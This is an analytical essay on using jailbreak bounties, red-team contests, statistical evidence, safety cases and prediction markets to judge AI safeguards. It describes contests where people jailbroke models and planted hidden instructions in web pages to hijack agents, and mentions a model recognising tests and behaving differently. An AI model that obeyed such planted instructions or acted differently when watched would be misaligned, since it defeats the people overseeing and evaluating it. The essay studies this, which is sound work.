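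The contest was due to end only when a set number of people had broken every model, so the organisers evidently expected every model to be broken.

Gray Swan's Matt Fredrikson told Kahn that contestants found it relatively easy to jailbreak every company's models. They often broke open models from Chinese developers within minutes. Models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but skilled contestants could usually break them within about a day. These times allow a fairer comparison between developers than results from separate bounties, because the same people attacked all the models under the same rules.

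In the October 2026 contest, contestants hid instructions in material that an AI agent would read while working, such as web pages, and tried to make the agent follow them. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, which sell this kind of system, sponsored the $300,000 in prizes. Contestants had to direct any AI agent they used, and risked a ban if they let one run unsupervised.

Gray Swan released new attack scenarios every week until 2 November, which gave people a reason to return instead of moving on to newer programmes. But frequent changes also prevent any one scenario from building a long record of staying unbroken. The $300,000 was divided among many prizes, so the total does not show how much a single break paid.

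### A pot that grew and a prize for defenders

Freysa, the agent whose pot grew with players' fees, paid its winner about as much as Anthropic paid out in total for its February demo. However, Freysa had received only 482 messages, while the demo had hosted more than 300,000 chats. The fee made the repeated trial and error that most jailbreaking depends on too expensive, so the pot in a game like this can grow large with very little testing.

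Nobody could dispute that Freysa had lost, because the money was gone. In Anthropic's demo, all four winning entries had passed every level, but Anthropic still had to decide which of them were universal jailbreaks.

The 2018 Unrestricted Adversarial Examples contest offered a prize for defences that lasted 90 days, but it has no published prize results. Anthropic's demo is one rough comparison, because the company also left its target unchanged while people attacked it. Its classifiers lasted five days against attackers who lacked the source code and trained model that the 2018 contest would have given them.

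### Reward size and time to a break

Jailbreaks have not come faster when rewards were higher. Gray Swan's contestants took about a day to break leading models for $1,000 or $2,000 each, while a $35,000 reward did not produce a universal jailbreak of Anthropic's two-stage system. The larger rewards were for harder targets, with newer safeguards and stricter tests, so this pattern doesn't show that higher pay discourages searchers.

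The same problem affects comparisons within one company's programmes. When Anthropic raised its top reward to $35,000 for the two-stage system, it also replaced four of the eight questions and gave searchers the old four, with their marking schemes, to practise on. It added 5% to the reward for each especially detailed answer and moved money from partial jailbreaks to universal ones. Any of these changes, or the new classifiers, could have affected the results.

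To measure how a reward affects the search for jailbreaks, an issuer has to change the reward while keeping the target the same, which has happened at least twice. In the February 2025 demo, the reward went from nothing to $20,000 after two days, and someone passed every level about three days later. The prize may have attracted better searchers or persuaded people to keep trying. But participants were also learning about the classifiers with each attempt, and might have succeeded just as soon without a prize.

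In the other case, OpenAI doubled the reward for GPT-5.5 in July 2026. Searchers then had 18 days to earn the larger sum before testing ended. Even if OpenAI published the outcome, one increase over such a short period would reveal little about how searchers respond to money.

Under a schedule like Schechter's, the reward would have risen while people attacked the same system. The amount on offer when someone reported a break would have shown roughly how much it took to buy one, as the price of a flaw does in Ozment's auction. Because Anthropic's $35,000 reward was fixed, nobody can tell whether it was slightly or many times too low to buy the universal jailbreaks that outside experts found.

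## What an unclaimed reward proves

Suppose an issuer offers a reward of R to anyone who breaks its system, and nobody claims it during the time t that the offer is open. The argument is that if a break had cost less than R, somebody would have found one and kept the difference, so breaking the system must cost more than R.

This follows only if several other things are true:

- People capable of breaking the system knew about the reward.
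- Enough of them tried, for long enough, while the reward stood at R.
- They expected the issuer to accept a real break and pay for it.
- Nobody who found a break could gain more by selling it elsewhere or keeping it.
- The published rules allowed the kinds of attack that the claim is about.

If any of these is false, the reward can go unclaimed however weak the system is, and an outsider can't tell the difference.

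Searchers who find a flaw and keep quiet are especially hard to rule out. M. Satyanarayanan, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in a 2005 column, quoted in the blog post *Quantifying Security*, that someone who finds a flaw during a public test may say nothing and exploit it many times after people start using the product.

Schechter had a partial answer for flaws that searchers sell. If a searcher sells copies of an exploit for less than the reward, any buyer can profit by reporting it to the issuer. This works only if the issuer accepts reports from people who don't reveal who found the flaw. OpenAI and Anthropic select the participants in their biology bounties, so someone who bought a jailbreak on a black market would first have to apply and be accepted. Schechter's answer also doesn't help if the finder wants to use the exploit rather than sell it.

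### How much an unclaimed reward should change a belief

Nobody can be sure that all these conditions hold, so an unclaimed reward can only make it more probable that a system is safe. A likelihood ratio measures how strong this evidence is. It is the probability of an unclaimed reward if the system is unsafe, divided by the probability of an unclaimed reward if the system is safe. Multiplying the old odds that the system is unsafe by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence of safety.

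Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated the ratio for red-teaming (attacking a system in order to test it) that finds nothing:

likelihood ratio = [(1 − q1) / (1 − q0)]ⁿ

Here n is the number of independent trials, q1 is the chance that one trial gets harmful output from an unsafe system, and q0 is the same chance for a safe system. The first four columns below are Kaur's examples, and the last shows how each result would change the belief of someone who initially thought the system equally likely to be safe or unsafe.

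| Test that finds nothing | q1 | q0 | Likelihood ratio | Chance the system is unsafe, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 520 fixed prompts | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.77 | 44% |
| One campaign by a skilled attacker | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 10% |
| Five campaigns that barely distinguish safe from unsafe | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 12% |
| Any number of campaigns with equal rates | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 50% |

Answering all 520 prompts harmlessly is almost no evidence that a model is safe, because the unsafe model does so 59% of the time and the safe one 77%. Kaur also expresses evidence in bits, each of which halves the odds that the system is unsafe. The 520 prompts provide 0.38 bits, and the single skilled campaign provides 3.17. Matching the campaign would take about 4,400 prompts at the same harm rates.

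When an attack is equally likely to succeed against safe and unsafe models, its failure provides no evidence of safety. Kaur's example is a method that breaks safe and unsafe models alike, so a single failure is just luck. In a bounty, the more likely reason for equal success rates is that nobody searches, which makes both rates zero.

Kaur chose the campaign rates to illustrate the formula and did not measure them. The formula is simpler for a bounty if "safe" means that no break exists. Then q0 is zero, apart from mistakes by the judge, and the ratio is the chance that searchers would miss an existing flaw. In the crowdsearch example, a $5,000 reward gave searchers a 37% chance of finding an existing flaw. The ratio is therefore 0.63, and an observer who started at 50% should still put the chance that the flaw exists at 39%. Adding the artificial bug raised the chance of discovery to 60%,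 which would lower the observer's estimate to 29%.

An accepted break is much stronger evidence than an unclaimed reward. If the test has a 1% chance of producing a false alarm on an unbreakable system, then by Kaur's reasoning, a reproduced break multiplies the odds that the claim is false by about 100.

#### Finding out whether the searchers could have succeeded

The formula is of little use without an estimate of q1. Kaur recommends a positive control, which means running the same procedure on a model known to have the weakness and counting the successes. Kaur says AI laboratories routinely build such models but almost none report the results.

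A bounty that has already produced breaks comes close to having a positive control, because there is some reason to think its searchers can break a weak system. Searchers found four universal jailbreaks of Anthropic's safeguards on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and none in later versions. The comparison is imperfect because the classifiers, the questions and some of the searchers had changed. OpenAI has announced no break in any round of its biology bounty, so outsiders can't tell whether its searchers would have broken a weak model under the same rules.

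A model that recognises a test and behaves differently during it would make q1 misleading. The positive control might fail the test as expected, while the model being evaluated doesn't show its weakness. Kaur considers this the most serious form of the problem for this method.

### Why hours and dollars are not evidence

Developers often report how many hours people spent attacking a system or how much money was on offer. The hours and money matter only if they made someone more likely to break an unsafe system. If people spend a thousand hours on methods that could never work, q1 stays at zero. Doubling a reward doesn't raise q1 unless it attracts new effort.

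In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (1993), Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues wanted to measure security the way engineers measure reliability. Engineers usually ask how long a machine will run before it fails. Littlewood and colleagues replaced time with effort, because a system can go for years without a breach if nobody attacks it. Their measure of security is the chance that a system survives a given amount of effort, which includes money, time, skill and experience. A rising reward grows with time rather than effort, so an observer still needs to know how much effort people put in each month.

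Adding up the hours may also give the wrong answer. In the simplest model Littlewood and colleagues considered, attackers are alike and independent, and they succeed at random at a constant rate λ. The chance that a system survives is then

P(no breach) = e^(−λ × total effort)

so a thousand people who each spend an hour are equivalent to one person who spends a thousand hours. Littlewood and colleagues doubted that this was realistic, and Anthropic's February 2025 demo supports them. Each of the four winners needed at least 33 hours, and the average was 50, according to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). If 3,700 people had each tried for one hour, they would probably have found nothing, although the total would have been the same.

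Effort can also become less productive as a search goes on, because attackers try their most promising ideas first. But they learn about the system as they work, which raises their chance of success. Littlewood and colleagues thought these effects might roughly cancel out but said that only experiments could settle the question.

#### Counting independent attempts

Kaur warns against counting every prompt as a trial. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, adjusting each based on the last answer, has completed one trial. A second trial requires another person to start fresh, without knowing what the first learned. By this standard, the 300,000 chats in Anthropic's demo were at most 339 trials, one for each participant.

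Even 339 may be too many, because people who use the same methods tend to fail together. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group of related trials and ρ is the correlation within it. Kaur applies the correction to prompts written from the same templates. With groups of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. If searchers' results were equally correlated, 25 searchers would provide about as much evidence as seven independent ones.

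A recent comparison suggests that a group of human searchers can miss a lot. In an October 2026 update to its safety roadmap, Anthropic described comparing an automated red-teaming system with submissions to the biology bounties it had run between April and September. The system and the human searchers had attacked three generations of classifiers using the same eight questions, which made 24 comparisons. The system beat the best human submission in 23 and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the human searchers had weeks or months.

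The comparison shows that more human hours would have been a poor substitute for a different kind of searcher. The AI refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, after 27 years of human work, was a more dramatic example. The comparison does not show that the automated system found a universal jailbreak, because it looked at the best result on each question.

### Schneier's case against cracking contests

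In *The Fallacy of Cracking Contests* (1998), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier argued on three grounds that contests are a terrible way to demonstrate security. Companies at the time would offer large prizes for breaking their firewalls or ciphers, then advertise the products as secure when nobody won.

Contests to break ciphers usually had unfair rules. Cryptographers assume that an attacker knows everything about a cipher except the secret key, but many contests gave entrants only an encrypted message and kept the method hidden. In the mid-1980s, the designers of a cipher called FEAL ran a contest like this, and nobody won. Cryptographers later studied the cipher itself, broke it repeatedly, and agreed that it was badly flawed.

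Schneier also objected that nobody controls the analysis. If ten people each spend 100 hours on a contest, they may all have tried the same things, and they may not have been competent. He doubted that this should count as 1,000 hours of analysis, and Littlewood and Kaur express the same doubt mathematically.

Finally, the prizes were too small. At $125 an hour, a conservative rate for a competent cryptographer in 1998, $10,000 paid for two weeks of work, which was not enough time to read through the code. A $100,000 prize might be worth a look, and $1 million began to be interesting. The searcher also risked finding nothing, losing to a rival or not being paid. Schneier thought experts would do better to take paid work or study systems they could publish a paper on.

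By the same arithmetic, OpenAI's $50,000 would pay for ten weeks at the 1998 rate. Anthropic calculated a higher rate for its own bounty in 2025. It estimated that a skilled searcher would need about 50 hours to find a high-quality universal jailbreak, so the top reward of $26,000 came to $520 an hour, assuming the searcher was certain to succeed. In the February demo, the company paid $55,000 for about 3,700 hours of work, or roughly $15 an hour across all participants.

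Schneier illustrated the argument with an offer of $10,000 to the first person to break into his home and steal a book. If nobody did, perhaps no burglar had heard of the offer, or the burglars were busy. Somebody might have forged the deeds to the house instead, or might have got in, looked around and decided to come back when there was something more valuable to take. *Re: The Fallacy of Cracking Contests* (1998), a reply on the cypherpunks mailing list, made this last possibility a fourth objection, arguing that some of the people skilled enough to win will keep quiet until the product ships because what they have learned will then be worth far more.

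#### How far the objections apply to AI

The complaint about hidden methods applies less to AI models than to ciphers. Most people who attack a commercial model have only the access that the developer sells, so a bounty that offers the same access is a fair test of what they can do. It is not a fair test of what someone who had stolen the model could do. Anthropic gives government testers deeper access and reported in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that this made their red-teaming more effective, so the public bounties probably understate what a well-informed attacker could achieve.

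Schneier accepted that a few contests were good. He praised the RSA challenges because researchers already wanted to factor large numbers, and the contest only drew attention to their work. His own company offered $10,000 for the best critical analysis of Twofish, a cipher it had designed. Entrants could win without breaking the cipher or meeting an arbitrary definition of success. A contest like that also produces written analyses, which outsiders can use to judge how thoroughly people have searched for flaws.

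Schneier thinks people should be persuaded by how much expert analysis a system has received, often over decades. Few AI safeguards could meet this standard, since their developers usually replace them within months.

### A certificate for surviving a public challenge

In 2007, Lie and Satyanarayanan replied in *Quantifying the Strength of Security Systems* that the faults Schneier had found were in how companies ran contests, not in contests themselves. Vendors had run their own contests under inconsistent rules, so nobody could compare the results. Lie and Satyanarayanan proposed that one trusted organisation should run them all, as Underwriters Laboratories tests electrical goods.

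A vendor submits its product and chooses the attack scenario, the reward and the length of the challenge. The organisation's own experts audit the product first, and if they find a flaw, the process stops. Otherwise the organisation opens the challenge to the public. A product that survives gets a certificate that states the scenario, the reward and the period, and expires after a few years because attackers improve. Customers can compare rival products that faced the same scenario. This develops an idea from Satyanarayanan's column, where a product's security rating consisted of the reward it had protected, how long it had protected it, and the year.

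The vendor pays a fee that is a fixed fraction of the reward. The organisation keeps the fee even if its auditors reject the product, and pays successful attackers from the fees it collects. It works like an insurer and makes money if its audits are good enough to keep weak products out of the challenges. This allows much larger rewards than most vendors could afford, perhaps several times a skilled person's annual salary.

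The proposal addresses several conditions for trusting an unclaimed reward. A well-known organisation would attract more capable searchers, who would have less reason to fear that a vendor would refuse to pay. The audit would provide some evidence even if few outsiders took part. However, the organisation pays the rewards from its own funds so, like an issuer, it would save money by rejecting a valid break. It would have to value its reputation more than any single payment.

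Because the fee is smaller than the reward, a vendor could also profit by planting a flaw and having an accomplice report it. The organisation would have to identify vendors and allow large rewards only for those with a record of strong products.

Lie and Satyanarayanan did not know how to combine the reward and the length of the challenge into one measure. They thought it unlikely that a product that lasted ten months was ten times as secure as one that lasted a month, or that $1 million would attract only ten times as many attackers as $100,000. They hoped game theory would provide a combined measure. Without one, customers could rank two products if one had both a larger reward and a longer challenge, but not if one had the larger reward and the other the longer challenge.

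They suggested that universities and open-source projects, which cannot afford large fees, could offer a small reward and run a long challenge. One of their examples was TeX, which they said people regarded as secure because no one had found a bug in it for so long. Fourteen years later, Knuth paid for five more errors. A long challenge does little to make up for a small reward if few people are searching.

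They also expected attackers to report flaws quickly for fear that a rival would report first, unless all the attackers colluded. This depends on rivals finding the same flaw independently, which was uncommon in Ozment's data on Microsoft. Satyanarayanan had been more cautious in an earlier column, assuming a large reward and a product that would protect only small sums once in use, so that an attacker would gain more by reporting a flaw than by hiding it.

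### Attackers who do not want money

Satyanarayanan's condition is close to Schechter's rule that a system which costs $1,000 to break can protect $100 from a thief. If an unclaimed reward is a lower bound on the cost to break a system, the system is safe for assets worth less than the reward. The rule depends on attackers comparing what they would spend with what they would earn. Littlewood and colleagues listed other motives, including revenge, curiosity and personal satisfaction. A person who wants to release a pathogen does not expect to make a profit, so the prospect of losing money would not stop them.

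A weaker version of the rule holds if the attacker has a limited budget. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) defines a "novice" as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. If breaking a model really costs more than $50,000, a novice cannot afford to pay an expert to do it, whatever their motive.

But the novice may not need to pay for the whole search. Someone with months of free time can put in time instead of money. And if a stranger finds a universal jailbreak and posts it online, everyone else can use it for free. This is an extreme case of the cost-spreading that Schechter excluded, since one person bears the whole cost.

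The rule also gives no protection against richer attackers, because a $50,000 reward is a poor guide to what a well-funded laboratory could do. In September 2026 WDBO, a US radio station, carried a report that Anthropic had aimed the safeguards on its 2025 models mostly at novices, because those models could not have given meaningful help to a sophisticated user doing dangerous biological research. The company said it could no longer be certain of this for its newer models.

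#### Harm far larger than any reward

An AI developer's bounty can be large enough even though a pandemic could cause many millions of times more damage than any developer offers. In crypto, the reward has to compete with the damage because a thief who breaks a protocol takes the money its users lose. Someone who starts a pandemic does not collect the damage as income, so the bounty has to compete with what that person would pay for a jailbreak, which may be a few thousand dollars.

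The size of the harm matters because it determines how sure people need to be. Kaur calculates the likelihood ratio that a test has to reach before release is justified as

required ratio = 1 / (L × O)

where L is how many times worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one, and O is the odds, before the test, that the model is unsafe. If a regulator considers an unsafe release 100 times worse and starts from even odds, the ratio has to be 0.01 or lower. Three independent campaigns with rates of 0.9 and 0.1 would achieve this, as would 9,204 harmless answers at the harm rates in the 520-prompt example.

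If an unsafe release is a million times worse, the required number of campaigns rises only to seven, but they would have to be independent, and each would need a 90% chance of breaking an unsafe model. If all seven teams overlook the same kind of attack, the calculation is worthless. Littlewood and colleagues advised researchers to begin with systems that needed only modest security. Engineers had had little success in proving software extremely reliable, and only systems that people break fairly often provide enough data to study.

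### How safety cases use bounty results

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of argument developers can make: that the model lacks dangerous abilities, that safeguards prevent it from causing harm, or that it is unlikely to attempt harm. A jailbreak bounty is mainly evidence about safeguards.

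Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends giving the red team extra advantages, because a real attacker might put in much more effort. It also recommends keeping the red team separate from the people who build the safeguards, so that they don't share blind spots. According to the paper, red-teaming can already measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous ability, but researchers still need to work out how that difficulty relates to overall risk.

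Clymer and colleagues proposed a way to do so. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent what an attacker would need. Each red-team member then tries to get answers, and the developer records how many requests they have fulfilled after each hour. These records go into a formula for the expected harm in a year:

expected harm = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of people who attempt the attack, D is the damage if one of them succeeds, p(t) is the chance of success after working for time t, and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to work. Safeguards reduce the harm by slowing attackers down. If an attacker could get 20 useful answers from an unprotected model in ten days, but needs 15 more days to find jailbreaks for the protected one, their chance of success on day 25 is what it would have been on day 10 without safeguards. By then many attackers will have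 given up. To find the risk that the model adds, the developer calculates the harm with the protected model and subtracts the harm without any model.

This calculation requires data on partial successes and how long each one took, as well as whether anyone claimed the top reward. If nobody gets any answers, the developer learns only that the safeguards lasted as long as people kept trying, and has to guess what would have happened after that.

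A bounty also covers only part of what Clymer and colleagues would require a developer to show.

| What the developer has to show | Evidence they propose | What a bounty can add |
|---|---|---|
| The test requests resemble those of real attackers | Judgement of outside experts | Nothing |
| The testers are more capable than novices and want to succeed | Proven skills, large payments, no shares in the company | Variety, and pay that depends on success |
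| Banning accounts slows attackers down | A separate test of how easily people get around bans | Little, unless the rules penalise bans |
| The tested safeguards are no stronger than those in use | A comparison of the two systems | Nothing, unless people attack the live product |
| The model behaves the same way in tests and in use | An argument that it has neither the motive nor the ability to fake its behaviour | Nothing |
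| The developer will respond before the risk becomes too high | A commitment to act within a month | Early warning of new jailbreaks |

The bounty in Clymer and colleagues' example continues after release. The developer also buys jailbreaks on black markets if the price falls below what a novice might pay, because jailbreaks could be on sale there even if nobody claims the reward. In one simulation, the risk took three months to rise above the acceptable level after a universal jailbreak suddenly appeared, so a month was enough time to respond. This result assumes that attackers need help from the model over a long period. Clymer and colleagues had no solution for harm that someone could cause with a few answers in a few days, and they described their calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs.

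The calculation also needs a figure for acceptable risk, which developers have been reluctant to give. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety policies of twelve AI companies, and all twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Without such a figure, nobody can say how large an unclaimed reward would have to be.

#### A developer's own argument

Anthropic made a similar argument for a real product in May 2025, when it introduced stronger protections for models that might significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It argued that it had placed significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm, but did not put a number on the risk because it thought no solid statistics existed.

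The company pointed out that searchers in the February demo had attacked a different set of classifiers from the ones in its products. The product classifiers were smaller and had to block fewer harmless requests, so they might be easier to break. To compare the two sets, the company replayed successful attacks from an early bounty. The classifiers that had survived thousands of hours of attack blocked 93.1%, and the new ones blocked 98.3%. Replaying old attacks lets some of the evidence carry over to a new system, but it cannot show how that system will handle attacks nobody has thought of yet.

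Anthropic expected a good, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten, because it would soon learn of each one and block it. In one test, training on earlier attacks reduced the success rate of later ones from 11% to 0.53%. Building a new classifier took less than an hour, although deploying it could take days. Anthropic did not argue that a universal jailbreak would cost more than its $26,000 reward. Its bounty and other tests had already found several jailbreaks, and it said it had effective fixes for them.

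In this argument, the bounty is more useful as an alarm than as proof of strength, and the company needs people to keep claiming rewards. It therefore promised to track how many people were looking for jailbreaks and whether anyone was selling them for more than the bounty paid, in which case it might raise the reward. The contents page of a later risk report by Anthropic lists the bounty beside classifiers, monitoring, access controls, threat intelligence, rapid response and protection against model theft.

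Each of these can fail without affecting the bounty. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors gave Anthropic feedback on its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Bounty searchers could not have discovered this, because the system they were attacking had the classifiers switched on.

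## Prediction markets on whether a claim will be broken

An unclaimed reward can at best show that breaking a system costs more than a certain sum. It doesn't show how likely somebody is to break the system this year, which a customer or regulator may care about more. A prediction market estimates that likelihood. People trade a contract that pays $1 if a stated event happens by a stated date, and nothing if it doesn't. If a contract on a named system being broken by December sells for 20 cents, traders as a group are treating a break as about 20% likely.

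If the price is 20 cents, someone who thinks the chance is 30% expects to profit by buying, because they expect an average of 30 cents back from each contract. Someone who thinks the chance is 10% expects to profit by selling. The price moves until buying and selling balance.

People traded contracts like this after the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. On Polymarket, a cryptocurrency-based prediction market, they bet on whether the government would rescind its ban on foreign use by the end of the month. CryptoSlate's *Will the US government rescind its ban on all foreign use* (2026) shows "Yes" at 29.5 cents and "No" at 70.5 cents on 17 June. A "Yes" and a "No" together pay $1 whatever happens, so their prices have to add up to about $1.

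### Why a price is not quite a probability of a flaw

A contract on whether a claim will be broken pays only if someone finds a flaw and demonstrates it. In 2016 the security researcher who blogs as sirdarckcat described the price as the probability that someone publishes an exploit before a given date. A price of 5 cents on the dollar could therefore mean that the system is strong or that nobody is trying to break it. Traders who hear that searchers have lost interest should sell, which lowers the price and makes the system look safer.

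Some buyers also want protection more than profit. In an example from sirdarckcat, Carlos looks after websites for about 100 small businesses, and a flaw in one plug-in would mean an extra hour of work for him. He buys contracts that pay if someone finds a flaw, to compensate him for that hour. Buyers like Carlos may accept a price above the true probability, as people do when they insure a house.

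Sometimes the prices can't be probabilities. Solflare's *When will Anthropic release Claude 5?* lists a 99% chance of a release before 1 September 2026 but only an 88% chance of one before 1 October, even though any release before September is also a release before October. At those prices, a trader could buy Yes for October at 88 cents and No for September at 1 cent, and be sure of getting back at least $1. If nobody had made that trade, either very few people were trading or the displayed prices were out of date.

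### Böhme's comparison of four markets

In 2005, Rainer Böhme, who researches the economics of security, proposed contracts on software flaws. In the abstract of his talk *Vulnerability markets*, he calls them "remote root derivatives", after the kind of flaw that gives a distant attacker full control of a machine. He also imagines the ratings company S&P publishing "a daily kernel hardness index" for the core of an operating system. Böhme later used the broader name "exploit derivatives" and compared them with bug bounties, vulnerability brokers and cyber-insurance.

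| Arrangement | Price | What the price indicates | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug bounty | The reward on offer | A lower bound on the cost to break, if capable people searched | Anyone |
| Vulnerability broker | What the broker pays for a flaw | What the flaw is worth to the broker's customers | Mainly the broker and the seller |
| Exploit derivative | The price of a $1 contract | The probability that somebody shows a break by a date | Anyone, at any time |
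| Cyber-insurance | The premium | The chance of a loss times its size, plus the insurer's costs and profit | Mainly the insurer and the customer |

Brokers buy software flaws from the people who find them and pass the details to a closed group of subscribers. According to Financial Cryptography's *The Market Price of a Vulnerability* (2006), Böhme noted that subscribers' yearly fees were more than ten times the reward for a single flaw. Kannan and Telang (2005), in *Market for Software Vulnerabilities?*, found that an unregulated market of this kind almost always serves society worse than CERT, which verifies reported flaws and then warns the public.

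Some brokers publish prices. Infosecurity Magazine's *The Murky Market for Zero-Day Bugs* reports that Zerodium began doing so in 2015 and has offered up to $1 million for flaws in the Tor browser. But advertised prices can be misleading. *What Is a Bug Worth?* describes a US criminal case involving the broker Operation Zero, which had advertised up to $20 million but paid about $162,000 per exploit. The exploits it bought may have been less valuable than the ones it advertised for, so the gap doesn't prove the offer was false.

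Criminal sales are also hard to interpret, because sellers can sell the same exploit more than once. In December 2005, Russian hacker groups sold copies of an exploit for Microsoft Windows at $4,000 each. Financial Cryptography took that price as a measure of how secure Windows was, but finding the flaw could have cost more than $4,000 and still been profitable.

Böhme judged exploit derivatives and insurance to be the acceptable options. Derivatives gave timely information, while insurance was probably expensive to arrange. He called this a qualitative assessment and a starting point for discussion. A later survey, *Navigating vulnerability markets and bug bounty programs*, favoured bounties, but compared them only with testing during development and with government purchases of flaws. It judged each policy by how well it gets flaws found and disclosed, so it doesn't contradict Böhme on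 which price is most informative.

### What a searcher could earn

Exploit derivatives would also pay people to search. sirdarckcat gives an example in which Mallory reviews a plug-in, finds nothing, and offers to pay $100 if anyone discovers a flaw within a year. She charges Carlos $10 for this promise, which implies a 10% chance of a flaw. Eve knows the plug-in better because she has repaired many of its flaws, and she sells the same promise for $5. Mallory can buy Eve's promise to cover her own and keep $5 whatever happens. Eve's knowledge has halved the price, and both women have earned money without finding a flaw.

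Someone who finds a flaw buys as many Yes contracts as possible and then reports it. $1,000 buys contracts that will pay $2,000 if they trade at 50 cents each, or $20,000 if they trade at 5 cents. The return therefore grows as traders become more confident in the product. This is somewhat like Schechter's reward, which grows while nobody claims it, except that no issuer has to set a schedule.

A searcher who has found a flaw can profit from buying Yes contracts only if other people are willing to sell them. Each purchase pushes the price up, and sellers have to worry that an eager buyer already has a working exploit, so they will ask for more or sell less. The searcher may also delay reporting the flaw while buying contracts slowly to avoid attention, which leaves the flaw unrepaired for longer.

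### A trading market for software flaws

Rao, Link and colleagues (2018) built Bugmark, a prototype market for contracts on flaws in open-source software. They presented it in *A Trading Market to Incentivize Secure Software* at WEIS, a workshop on the economics of security. Some contracts pay according to whether developers have fixed a known bug, and others according to whether someone has found a new vulnerability in a named project.

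In the main example, Adam wants a bug fixed within two weeks. He buys 200 "unfixed" units at 80 cents each and puts $160 into escrow. Beth, a developer, takes the other side at 20 cents each and deposits $40. If the project's issue tracker (its public list of bugs) shows the bug as fixed on the final day, Beth receives the whole $200; otherwise, Adam does.

Beth can also sell her position early. If she does half the repair and the price of "fixed" rises to 40 cents, she can sell to Charles for $80 and make $40 from her partial work. Charles then finishes the repair and collects the $200. An ordinary bounty usually pays only the person who submits the final result, so people have less reason to share partial progress.

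The market pays whoever holds the winning shares, even if someone else did the work. A trader who notices that a repair is nearly finished can buy "fixed" and profit while the developer gets nothing. In a market on vulnerabilities, someone who overhears that a report is coming could likewise profit from the searcher's work.

The 80 cents Adam paid is also a poor estimate of the chance that the bug would stay unfixed, since he was paying for a repair and hoped to lose his money. Rao and colleagues point out that a trader who thinks a task is impossible places the same bet as one who wants to pay to have it done. In Bugmark, the price alone doesn't show whether a buyer is forecasting or offering a bounty.

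The simulation by Rao and colleagues tested only the software. Automated traders with no knowledge of the bugs traded lots of 30 to 50 units on five issues, choosing sides and prices at random. The system matched their offers and formed contracts as intended. Because the trades were random, the simulation could not show whether real prices would predict anything or whether real developers would fix more bugs. Rao and colleagues left thin trading and manipulation as open questions.

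### The markets that exist

Markets on whether somebody will break a named AI system seem to be very rare. According to sirdarckcat, two prediction-market projects, BeeWise and Consensus Point, briefly experimented with exploit derivatives in 2011. Most contracts on AI are about broader trends or what governments and companies will do. Several are on Manifold, where people trade with play money called mana.

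| Question | Market | Price of Yes | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will jailbreaks be solved in principle by the end of 2024? | Manifold | 4% | 95 traders, 17,000 mana |
| Will a leading open-weight model reliably withstand jailbreaks by January 2027? | Manifold | 51% | 7 traders, 116 mana |
| Will a large hack rely heavily on a language model by 2025? | Manifold | 16% | 7 traders, 209 mana |
| Will the US lift its ban on foreign use of Fable 5 by 30 June 2026? | Polymarket | 29.5% | 190 traders, $24,850 traded |
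| Will US customers get Fable 5 back by 30 June 2026? | Polymarket | 41% | $5,800 in open orders |
| Will US customers get Fable 5 back by 17 July 2026? | Polymarket | 88% | $10,600 in open orders |

The closest thing to a market on a safety claim is *Will 'jailbreaks' in large language models be solved in principle*, which John David Pressman opened in 2024. In the discussion below it, Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that three models were still unbroken in Gray Swan's championship. Others replied that these models also refused harmless requests, such as how to grow roses, and Pressman agreed that a model had to be good enough for a company to release. Traders could take both facts into account, and the price was 4% by December.

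The price may have left out much of what these people knew. One participant declined an invitation to buy contracts, saying that productive work was a better way to keep score. Another wanted to bet on No but held back after seeing their own name on a list of possible judges.

A price set by seven traders is weak evidence of what experts believe. *Open-weight SOTA AI system that can reliably withstand jailbreaking*, which concerns models that anyone can download, gives a 22% chance of success by January 2026, 51% by January 2027 and 57% by January 2028. There is no obvious reason to expect almost five times as much progress in 2026 as in 2027, so a few small bets probably set each figure separately.

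Real money doesn't guarantee an active market either. Orrery's page *Will Claude Fable 5 be restored for US customers by June 30?* showed $40.39 of trading in a day, and its page *Will Claude Fable 5 be restored for US customers by July 17?* showed $228.41. Both pages warned that small orders could move the price.

The price of a crypto protocol's token is a rough substitute for a prediction market contract on whether the protocol will be robbed. In 2016, an attacker took ether worth tens of millions of dollars from The DAO, an investment fund run by smart contracts, and the price of its tokens fell. But token prices also move with the rest of the crypto market, so they don't directly show the probability of a theft.

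### Disputes over settlement

Small differences in a contract's wording can matter a lot. In mid-June 2026, Kalshi, Polymarket's main US rival, reported a 57% chance that Anthropic would restore access to Fable 5 before 1 July. The Polymarket contract on lifting the ban for all foreign users stood at 29.5% for almost the same deadline. The two prices were compatible because Anthropic could have restored access for Americans only. Struct (2026) shows how detailed one such contract had to be. It covered an order that officials had "rescinded, waived, modified, or otherwise lifted", provided an official announcement clearly said so. Only 14 people had traded it, for $334.

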